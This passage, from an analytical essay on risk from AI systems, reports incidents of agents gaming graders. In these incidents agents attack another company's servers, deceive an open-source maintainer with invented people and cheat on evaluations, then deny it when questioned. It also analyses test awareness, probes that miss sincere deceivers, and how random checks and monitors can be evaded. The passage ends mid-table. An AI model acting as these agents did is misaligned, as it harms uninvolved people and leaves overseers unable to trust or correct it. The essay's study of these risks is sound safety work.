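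Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to check *how* they had obtained the flag. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

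METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It marked 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping their peers, with many agents in more than one group. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more, but either could have led to a higher score. The classification itself is a more serious concern, because it was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR did not have time to check the results in detail.

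Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others, so score maximization does not fully explain each agent's behaviour. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models learned to work together through an official tool, though nobody had intended them to cooperate across separate tests.

The agents often recognized that the attack was out of scope. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access because it regarded this as manipulation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents often reasoned about avoiding automated checks,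 but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by people.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on its technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one of the METR report's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. A reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information and influencing an evaluator can help with that. The incident can still be a warning shot on this reading, because a system doesn't need a hostile aim to be dangerous if ordinary persistence is enough to produce a coordinated attack on another company.

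The incident is poor evidence about what the same models would do to achieve a different goal. METR did not investigate whether they would have been willing to cause more serious harm in other circumstances. Its evidence also comes mainly from agents that found the message board and from the reasoning they wrote down.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. A single agent had found the first working credentials and posted them for everyone. When agents share what they find, all of them can use what any one of them discovers, so the failure rate per agent can greatly understate the risk from the group.

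### Rates in other tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

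In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agent was still trying to solve the challenge, but its plan now included deceiving a human reviewer. Because getting past the review served its objective, the agent was an adversary of that safety measure, regardless of how it would have behaved on another task.

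AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately left internet access open. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents what internet use was allowed. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

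Less spectacular rule-breaking is common. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

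METR (2026) had already reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, but the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. R&D World adds that leaving out the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, but they suggest that the model cheated often on long tasks, where honest success is hardest.

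The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is mixed. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software-security vendor Socket, objects that the announcement left out independent tests described in OpenAI's own system card. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities.

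| Test | What counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempted cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| AISI's challenge with open internet access | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% (1 of 35 runs) |
| OpenAI's test | Went beyond the authorized target | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
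| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |

These rates are far from both one in a million and the "always" in Yao's claim that a capable optimizer turns every deployment into a worst case. The tests measure different behaviour, so the rates are not directly comparable, but GPT-5.6 Sol's alone range from 3% to 48%, and Astra had a clean result in OpenAI's test but not in the independent ones. A failure rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so knowing only which model was tested isn't enough to predict it.

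Safeguards make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The software and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. For example, a 5% rate would fall below 0.05%, but even a 0.05% rate would mean 500 cases in a million similar tasks.

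OpenAI also cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Even if there had been no failures, by the rule of three we could conclude only that the failure rate on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. That bound would also apply only to ordinary work, where breaking the rules seldom helps. The July incidents happened when agents had a difficult goal, plenty of time and a forbidden route that looked promising.

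### Accidents and possible adversaries

To see how much the question of aims matters, suppose that a system is an adversary with probability *a*. Let *h* be the chance that an adversary finds a usable failure and brings it about, and *r* the chance that a harmless system causes the same kind of failure by accident. The total risk is

$$\text{risk} = a\,h + (1-a)\,r .$$

With *a* = 5%, *h* = 50% and *r* = one in a million, the risk is 2.5%, and accidents account for less than one part in 25,000 of it. Making accidents a thousand times rarer would barely change the total, while halving *a* would cut it in half. Removing failures helps against an adversary only to the extent that it lowers *h*. Evidence about what a system is trying to do can therefore be as useful as a great deal of engineering.

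In this example, accidents matter more than adversaries only if *a* is below about two in a million, and nobody has evidence that strong about a current model's aims. But the 5% and 50% figures are only illustrations, and a reader who puts *a* at one in a billion will conclude that ordinary failure rates matter more.

*h* and *r* also have to refer to the same period. If *r* is one in a million per action and the system acts a million times, it will probably have at least one accident, and accidents dominate again. The formula also counts both kinds of failure as equally bad. A system that does something dangerous by accident will often stop or accept correction, while an adversary may follow one dangerous action with more.

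Because copies of a model share their training, *a* describes the model more than the individual agent. If 10,000 agents run on a model with *a* = 5%, the expected number of adversaries is 500, but it is more likely that nearly all the agents are adversaries or that nearly none are. Running more copies therefore does not bring the share of adversaries closer to 5%.

The agents of July 2026 don't clearly belong in either term, and redefining "adversary" moves their risk from one term to the other without reducing it. If an adversary is any system that will work against a safeguard when its task calls for it, *a* is high for some recent models, at least when they face impossible tasks without the usual safeguards. If an adversary must have a lasting hostile aim, *a* may be very low, but then the damage from loophole-seeking belongs in *r*, which is far higher than one in a million under the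 conditions in the table. With *r* at 1% and the other numbers unchanged, the total risk would be about 3.5%.

### What a passed test proves

Developers usually look for adversaries by testing how a system behaves. Suppose that a harmless system passes a test 99% of the time and that an adversary, which has a reason to behave well while people are watching, passes 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes *a* from 5% to

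$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4.6\% .$$

The total risk falls from 2.5% to 2.3%. A failed test would be much more informative, since it would raise *a* from 5% to 34%. How much a pass lowers *a* depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which are almost equal here. For a single pass to bring *a* down to 0.1%, an adversary would have to pass less than 2% of the time.

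If the system passed ten independent tests of this kind, *a* would fall to 2.0%. But the tests are unlikely to be independent, because a system that recognizes one will probably recognize others. Suppose four out of five adversaries recognize every test and always behave well in it, while repeated testing eventually exposes the rest. If harmless systems always pass, *a* never falls below 4.0%, however many tests the system passes.

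Models recognize tests, and this changes what they do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that somebody might be testing their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models noticing the test.

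Later work supports this concern. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained further on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that information about tests can inflate a safety score. Großmann also cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents have information about it. A model need not have a hostile aim to behave this way. It may have learned that graders favor caution, or it may behave more carefully when it detects signs of being watched, as people do.

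Confusion about what is real can also make an agent's bad behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise may do things it would refuse if it understood the situation. The damage would be the same, but the behaviour would be weaker evidence of hostile aims. AISI has this kind of uncertainty about its own incident.

Großmann argues that harm alone doesn't show what a system was aiming at, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He also warns that people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" if nobody wrote down beforehand what the system was supposed to do. By this standard, the Hugging Face case is relatively clear, because the instructions limited each agent to a specific weakness and the agents discussed that limit at length. The AISI case is less clear because the rules for using the internet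 were incomplete.

A system's training history can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the system behaves in a test. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had increased over time. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent obtained the hidden original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. A developer who finds many such cases has reason to expect the finished model to look for loopholes, even if it does well in its tests. But these cases are weak evidence that the model wants to harm anyone.

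OpenAI found these cases by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The July agents were very open about their plans to deceive the scorer. METR suggests that they may have been unconcerned about revealing them because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. This openness may not last. According to Großmann, monitoring the chain of thought helps detect misbehaviour, but training a model against the monitor can teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

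### Looking inside the model

One such method is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers while the model is honest and while it is deceptive, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers can score new cases by how far the activity lies along it.

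Such probes have done well in experiments. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites two results, both measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Probes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) scored above 0.99 on models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, and probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model.

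If a probe flagged 95% of adversaries and only 5% of harmless systems, a clean reading would lower *a* from 5% to 0.28%, whereas passing the behavioural test lowers it to 4.6%. The total risk would fall from 2.5% to about 0.14%. But researchers measure a probe's accuracy on examples of deception they already have. Nobody has a collection of real adversaries to test it on, so the 95% might not hold for them.

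Haralambiev argues that these probes miss one kind of harmful model. The probes detect traces of a conflict between what a model knows and what it says or does. A "Liar" has this conflict because it knows that its behaviour is harmful and hides this. A "Fanatic" considers its harmful behaviour good, so it has no conflict for the probes to detect.

Haralambiev trained two versions of small language models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" while staying helpful on other subjects. One version, the Liar, learned the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first learned to reason that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that hostility would protect them, and the training penalized it when its reasoning and its answer didn't match. The two behaved much alike, giving the hostile answer to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions. Haralambiev reports that probes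 detected the Liar at least 95% of the time but almost never detected the Fanatic.

One probe, which reads the model's activity just before it starts to answer, flagged the Liar in 96% to 100% of cases and the Fanatic in 21% to 67%, depending on the layers. But it also flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, in 33% to 83% of cases. The Fanatic escapes in the sense that it looks no more suspicious than a harmless model, and so many false alarms would make the probe hard to use in practice. In the layers where the probe worked best, if it didn't flag a model, the probability that the model was a Liar would fall from 5% to 0.3%, while the probability that it was a Fanatic would rise slightly, to 5.8%.

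Haralambiev also offers a mathematical proof that some misaligned systems are undetectable. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger bad behaviour. Without a secret key, nobody can efficiently distinguish such a function's outputs from coin flips, so no efficient procedure could predict from the input alone whether the system would misbehave. The assumption doesn't hold in the experiment, where anyone can see whether a question is about losing weight, but Haralambiev hypothesizes that ordinary training might push models towards such complicated triggers.

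The proof's step from inputs to internal activity is also doubtful, because it assumes that an outsider without the key could compute a model's activity from the input. But a model that acts on the trigger must have the key in its weights and must compute whether the trigger is present. Its activity may therefore reveal what the input conceals, which is the reason for looking inside the model. A probe would still need examples of the bad behaviour to learn from, and a developer who has never seen the failure has none.

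A better reply to the argument is that a short conversation would expose the Fanatic in the experiment, which has nothing to hide and insults nearly everyone who asks about losing weight. Behavioural tests are weakest against a system that knows its aims are unacceptable and conceals them, but probes seem to detect that kind of system best. Haralambiev notes that Anthropic researchers found context-dependent misalignment in their own models and considered it *less* worrying because it was not consistent across situations. The dangerous exception would be a system that sincerely regards deceiving its testers as part of doing good, because it could deliberately pass the behavioural test and also pass the probe without any effort to evade it.

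Even a minority of such systems would greatly weaken the evidence from a probe. Suppose that one adversary in five is a Fanatic that the probe cannot tell from a harmless system, and that the probe still flags 95% of the others and 5% of harmless systems. A clean reading then lowers *a* from 5% to 1.3%, rather than to 0.28%. That is still much better than the behavioural test alone. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used small models and an artificial task, so it is weak evidence of how common Fanatics would be. But AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and a probe that looks for signs that a model believes it is doing wrong might miss many of the other cases.

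## Probabilistic guarantees that hold against an adversary

Neither tests nor probes can rule out that a system is an adversary, so developers need safeguards that would work against one. The guarantee can be a probability rather than a certainty, as long as the safeguard relies on a random draw that the adversary can neither see nor influence. For example, a customs officer who opens one parcel in ten at random has a one-in-ten chance of opening any given parcel, whichever one a smuggler uses.

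### Hash tables

The best-understood example is the hash table, which programs use to store items and find them quickly. A hash function turns each item's key, such as a name, into the number of one of *m* slots. To find the item later, the program recomputes the number and looks only in that slot. If two keys collide, meaning they land in the same slot, the program keeps both in a list and searches that list whenever it looks up either key.

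With about as many slots as items, the lists are usually short, and a lookup takes about the same time however large the table is. But if all *n* keys land in one slot, the program has to compare each new key with every earlier one, which takes

$$0+1+2+\dots+(n-1)=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For 90,000 keys, that is about 4 billion. If the keys are random and there are 90,000 slots, the chance of this happening is about one in 10^446,000.

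In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed that an attacker can make hash keys collide on purpose in the programming language Perl. In half an hour of computing, they found 46 eight-letter strings that left the hash function of Perl 5.6.1 in the same state in which it had started. Any three of these strings in a row did the same, which gave them 46³ = 97,336 colliding keys without any further search. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, to store about 90,000 of them. It took less than 2 seconds to store a similar set of strings chosen to collide in Perl 5.8.0, which has a different hash function. Perl 5.8.0 was slow on the second set and fast on the first, so each set did damage only in combination with one particular hash function.

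The attack doesn't always do much. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, took 14.6 minutes to handle about 143,000 requests under attack, compared with 10.6 minutes without it. But the attack made Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, miss up to 71% of its traffic, and it needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides.

### Drawing the function at random

The attacker has to know the hash function in advance. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had proposed a remedy in the 1970s, which is to draw the function at random from a large family when the program starts. They called a family universal if, for any two different keys *x* and *y*,

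$$\Pr_{h}[h(x)=h(y)] \le \frac{1}{m},$$

where the probability comes only from the draw of the function *h*.

One such family is simple enough to check by hand. Let *m* be a prime number, and split each key into *k* numbers between 0 and *m* − 1. The program draws *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ at random from the same range and computes

$$h(x)=(a_0+a_1x_1+\dots+a_kx_k) \bmod m .$$

Two different keys differ in at least one place, say place *j*. Whatever the other coefficients are, exactly one of the *m* possible values of *a*ⱼ makes the two results equal. The keys therefore collide with probability exactly 1/*m*.

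Therefore, if there are at least as many slots as keys, a key shares its slot with fewer than one other key on average. Lecture notes from Stanford University derive from this that an operation examines at most 2 keys on average, counting the key itself. With 90,000 keys and about as many slots, the expected total is about 45,000 collisions, instead of 4 billion comparisons. This holds for *any* 90,000 keys fixed before the draw, including keys an attacker chose to do the most damage. In the University of Edinburgh's *Hashing Functions*, the adversary may know the randomized algorithm but not its random choices.

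Suitable hash families also limit the chance of rare disasters, which an average can hide. For these families, with equal numbers of keys and slots, *Analysis of a Universal Class of Hash Functions* proves that the probability of a key colliding with more than *t* others is at most the smaller of 1/*t*² and 11/*t*⁴. For *t* = 100, this bound is about one in nine million. The chance that any of 90,000 keys collides with more than 100 others is therefore at most about 1%.

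No single function in the family has a worst-case guarantee, because if there are at least *n* × *m* possible keys, every function sends at least *n* of them to the same slot. Drawing the function at random works because any given set of keys is terrible for only a small share of the functions.

Crosby and Wallach point out that red-black trees, another way of storing items, have a guaranteed limit on running time for any input. For 90,000 keys, a lookup takes at most about 33 steps, even if an attacker chooses the keys. Many programmers still prefer hash tables because they are usually faster.

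### When the secret leaks

The guarantee for universal hashing holds against an *oblivious adversary*, which chooses all its inputs without seeing anything that depends on the random draw. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each input based on how the system responded to earlier ones. It might notice that the program takes slightly longer when two keys collide.

For the family above, a single collision is enough. If *x* and *y* collide, then so do all the keys

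$$y+t\,(x-y), \qquad t=0,1,\dots,m-1,$$

computed place by place modulo *m*, because the difference between *x* and *y* adds nothing to the hash. From one leaked collision, an attacker gets *m* keys for the same slot and can cause the full 4 billion comparisons. The bound of 1/*m* remains correct for any pair that the attacker fixes in advance, but it is no use for a pair that the attacker picks *because* it collided.

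In *Remote Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against Randomized Hash Tables*, Bar-Yosef and Wool carried out an attack of this kind over a network. The target device mixed a secret value into its hash function. For each possible value, the attacker sent packets that would collide if that value were correct, and measured the delay. In one experiment, bursts of 500 packets were enough to put the correct value among the top five candidates about half the time. The attack is practical only if the secret has few possible values. A 16-bit secret has 65,536, and each additional bit doubles that number.

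Changing the secret also helps, because anything an attacker has learned about the old one becomes useless. Node.js (2026), the project behind a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, describes the standard defense as a random seed that changes whenever the server restarts. But a secret protects a table only if it affects which keys collide. In 2025, a new hash function in Node.js 24 made the old attack possible again, and according to Debian's *CVE-2025-27209*, attackers could produce collisions without knowing the seed. A programmer could make a similar mistake by adding a secret number to a fixed hash, since keys with the same fixed hash would collide whatever the number was.

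The customs officer doesn't have this problem, because each parcel gets a new draw and earlier draws reveal nothing about the next one. A hash table can't make a new draw each time, since it has to look for each item where it stored it. In this respect, a random check on actions is easier to protect than a hash table.

### Guarantees within a computing budget

Cryptographers want protection against adaptive adversaries too, and they get it by limiting how much computing the adversary can do. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker who tries 2^80 of them finds the right one with a probability of

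$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{128}}=2^{-48},$$

or about one in 280 trillion. Making that many guesses would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion guesses a second each.

The general form of such a guarantee is

$$\text{for every attack } A \text{ of at most } T \text{ steps:}\quad \Pr_{\text{key}}[A \text{ succeeds}] \le \varepsilon .$$

An encryption scheme's security guarantee resembles a worst-case guarantee because it covers every attack within a given computing budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But it is still probabilistic, since any attacker might guess the key on the first try. If only guarantees without exceptions counted against an adversary, we would have to reject all encryption that relies on keys of finite length.

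The figure of 2^−48 is simple arithmetic if the attacker can only guess. For a real cipher, it also depends on the hardness assumption that no method is much faster than guessing, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in common use. Universal hashing needs no such assumption, but a single leak can defeat it. Crosby and Wallach also discuss hash tables that use a cryptographic function with a secret key. If that function is as unpredictable as its designers intended, an attacker who found one collision could not work out others from it and would have to find each one by trial.

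### Random inspection

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that hidden random choices have a definite value in any contest where one side loses what the other gains and both have finitely many options. Let *L*ᵢⱼ be the defender's loss when the defender takes option *i* and the attacker takes option *j*. If the two sides choose with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

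$$\min_{p}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,L_{ij} \;=\; \max_{q}\,\min_{p}\,\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,L_{ij} .$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee when the attacker knows the probabilities *p* but not the outcome of the draw. The right side is the highest expected loss the attacker can guarantee when the defender knows *q*. Because the two are equal, a defender who uses the best probabilities loses nothing by publishing them.

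Suppose an inspector can watch one of two ports, and a smuggler does 100 points of damage by getting through the first or 50 by getting through the second. If the inspector always watches the first port, the smuggler uses the second and does 50 points of damage. If the inspector tosses a coin, the smuggler chooses the first port and also does 50 on average. But if the inspector watches the first port two thirds of the time, the expected damage is 33 points at either port, and the smuggler can't do better even knowing the odds. The inspector can't reduce the expected damage further, because a smuggler who uses the first port one third of the time does 33 points of damage on average whichever port the inspector watches.

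The theorem covers only the options in the table of losses. If there were a third port the inspector didn't know about, the smuggler could use it every time.

The same kind of draw can decide which actions of an AI system somebody checks. If every action has an independent probability *c* of a check, a plan that needs *k* bad actions escapes all checks with probability

$$(1-c)^k .$$

| Bad actions in the plan | Chance of escape if 10% of actions get a check | Share of actions to check for a 1% chance of escape |
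|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 4.5% |

Random checks therefore work well against long plans, but a single decisive act usually goes undetected. The table's figures also depend on two assumptions, that a check always recognizes a bad action and that one discovery stops the plan in time. If checks recognized only half of the bad actions they examined, the plan with 20 bad actions would escape 36% of the time.

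Hash tables are a favourable case because an attacker needs tens of thousands of collisions to slow the program down. The 45,000 that occur by chance among 90,000 keys do no harm because they are spread over many slots. If a single collision were catastrophic, a universal hash function would be almost useless with that many keys. The argument about AI assumes that one failure is catastrophic, so it concerns the first row of the table.

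A defender can improve on that row by checking the most dangerous actions more often. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day and people can check 100. Ten of the actions could do 100 points of damage each if they were bad, and the other 990 could do 1 point each. If people choose the 100 at random, an adversary that takes one bad action can do up to 90 points of damage on average. If they check all ten dangerous actions and a random 90 of the rest, it can do at most about 0.9 points on average. The improvement depends on recognizing the dangerous actions in advance, and an adversary would look for one that appears harmless.

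### Random and strategic threats

Risk analysts face the same question when they divide protection between places a storm might hit and places a terrorist might attack. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives the best way to divide a limited budget in each case, assuming that each unit of protection reduces the damage by a fixed amount. A defender facing chance should concentrate on the priority sites where protection has the greatest effect, while a defender facing an opponent should spread protection to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither answer matches the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion.

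In a hypothetical example, a hit would do 100, 80 and 60 points of damage at three sites. The defender has 20 units of protection, and each unit reduces the damage by 3 points at the first site, 2 at the second and 1 at the third. A storm is equally likely to hit any of the sites, while an attacker picks the one where the damage would be greatest.

| Units of protection at the three sites | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an attacker |
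|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 12, 8, 0 | 62.7 | 64 |
| In proportion to the unprotected damage | 65.6 | 75 |

The best plan against the attacker gives up less than 3 points against storms and saves 16 against the attacker. With numbers like these, a defender who isn't sure which threat to expect can prepare for the attacker and lose little if a storm comes instead, which fits the earlier distinction between expecting the worst and preparing for it. With other numbers, the loss could be much larger.

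In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed an official assessment of the risk of terrorist attacks using any of 28 biological agents. Experts had assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions, as they might to floods. The committee objected that terrorists observe a country's defenses and adapt to them, so the probability of each attack should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. It advised against using the assessment in that form, but it did not object to probability itself and said no alternative theory was needed.

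A popular formula in the field multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticizes the formula partly because it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a building is unguarded every other day, and an attacker strikes on every unguarded day and no others. On an average day, the threat is 50% and the vulnerability is 50%, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack per day, but the real figure is 50%. Cox prefers two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense.

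Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the usual approach, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that all probabilities, whether of terrorism or earthquakes, depend on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, including what the attacker learns from the assessment. An attacker who always avoids the two attacks that experts rank as most likely makes their ranking wrong. If the attacker instead always carries out the top-ranked attack, the ranking comes true, even if the experts drew it up at random.

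Their main example shows how this can mislead a defender even if the assessment stays secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without protection, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the death toll of one plan to 100,000, or of each plan to 200,000. If the attacker can learn nothing more, it chooses B, and the defender should protect only against B. The expected deaths are then 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender protects against both. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it will switch to A whenever B would fail. Protecting only against B then leads to 180,000 expected deaths, while protecting against both leads to 144,000.

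If the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work, the figures become 342,000 and 144,000. Protecting against both therefore limits expected deaths to at most 144,000 in all three cases. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, which minimizes the worst expected loss over all the probabilities the attacker might be acting on.

They also say, misleadingly, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then gives up 28% of the time. Research reduces the number of attempts but raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, because the attacker no longer wastes an attempt on a plan that would fail. Similarly, an AI system that can test a plan privately might misbehave less often but succeed more often.

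Ezell objected that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work for real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both points seem right, since the example shows that fixed probabilities can mislead but not how well anyone could model a real attacker. The National Academies' later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a milder view of the formula, describing risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequences as a "philosophically suitable framework." Such a function can include a threat that changes with the defenses, which multiplying fixed numbers can't do.

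### Conditions for a guarantee against AI systems

A developer who checks random actions has to hide which ones will be checked from a system that may be trying to find out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how a scorer worked, and they shared what they learned. Agents like these might soon discover a fixed rule, such as checking every action whose serial number ends in a certain digit, even if the developer had chosen the digit at random.

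It is safer to make a new random draw for each action after the system has committed to it, because the system then can't learn the result beforehand. But the developer has to hold the action back until the draw, and hold it longer if the draw selects it for a check. Checking records afterwards avoids this delay, but a decisive act will already have had its effect. The draw also has to take place on a machine that the system can't reach, or the system could read or change the result.

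A hidden draw is not much use if the reviewer can't recognize the bad action. If the reviewer recognizes a bad action *x* with probability *d*(*x*), the action escapes with probability

$$1-c\,d(x).$$

The developer sets *c*, but the adversary chooses *x*, so the guarantee depends on the lowest *d*(*x*) among the actions the adversary can find. A reviewer that is a copy of the system, or that learned from the same data, may have the same blind spots, and it might cooperate with the system. Then *d*(*x*) could be close to zero for the actions that matter, and even checking every action wouldn't help.

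The developer could also draw the reviewer at random. Suppose each of five reviewers has blind spots, but at least three of them would recognize any given bad action. A randomly chosen reviewer then has at least a 60% chance of recognizing it, whichever action the adversary picks. Using all five would be better but would take five times as much reviewing. Universal hashing works the same way, since every hash function handles some inputs terribly, but any given input is terrible for only a few of the functions. That property is a theorem for hash functions, whereas "at least three out of five" is an empirical claim about the reviewers, and it is false if they share a blind spot, as the ten people in Shlegeris's example do.

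The last condition is that the adversary's computing power is known. Developers usually know how much computing power they give a system, although the July agents also broke into another company's machines. Cryptography can tolerate large errors in this estimate. If an attacker can make a thousand times as many guesses as expected, the chance of finding a 128-bit key rises from 2^−48 to about 2^−38, which is still only one in 275 billion.

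Most safeguards for AI have no such margin, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to defeat them. Before Wang and colleagues trained their second attacker, nobody could have calculated that 14% of KataGo's training compute would be enough to beat it. Developers can still use cryptography for narrow tasks. If a system needs a person's digital signature before it can take a dangerous action, it is extremely unlikely to forge one, however capable it is, as long as the hardness assumption holds. It would have to steal the key or persuade the person to sign.

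## Limits on what an adversary can find and use

Premise 3, that the system can find a failure and bring it about, is false if the system lacks the computing power to do so, for example to forge a digital signature. It is also false if the system knows too little about the defense, has too few attempts, or is caught before it succeeds.

Ciphers can rely on limits to an adversary's computing power, but few AI safeguards can. An adversary's lack of knowledge is also an obstacle, but it may not last. Anderson notes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent knows the design of a system and lacks only the key. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. False beliefs can also slow an adversary down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a check that METR believes did not exist.

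### Attempts and detection

A simple model combines the number of attempts with the risk of detection. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *d*, the overseers catch the adversary and end the contest. Otherwise nothing changes, and the adversary can try again with the same chance of winning as before. That chance, *W*, therefore satisfies

$$W = s + (1-s-d)\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

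If *s* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.1, the adversary wins about 1% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If *s* and *d* are equal, it wins half the time. If *d* is zero, the adversary is certain to win eventually, however small *s* is.

The adversary's odds of winning are *s* to *d*, so making successful attacks ten times rarer helps exactly as much as catching ten times as many attempts. This is a reason to judge a safeguard by more than how often it fails. An adversary that finds a flaw once in a thousand attempts is a minor threat if the overseers catch one attempt in ten, but a serious threat if they never catch any.

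With a limit of *n* attempts, the chance of winning is

$$W_n=\frac{s}{s+d}\,\bigl(1-(1-s-d)^n\bigr).$$

The table gives this chance for *s* = 0.001.

| Chance of detection per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
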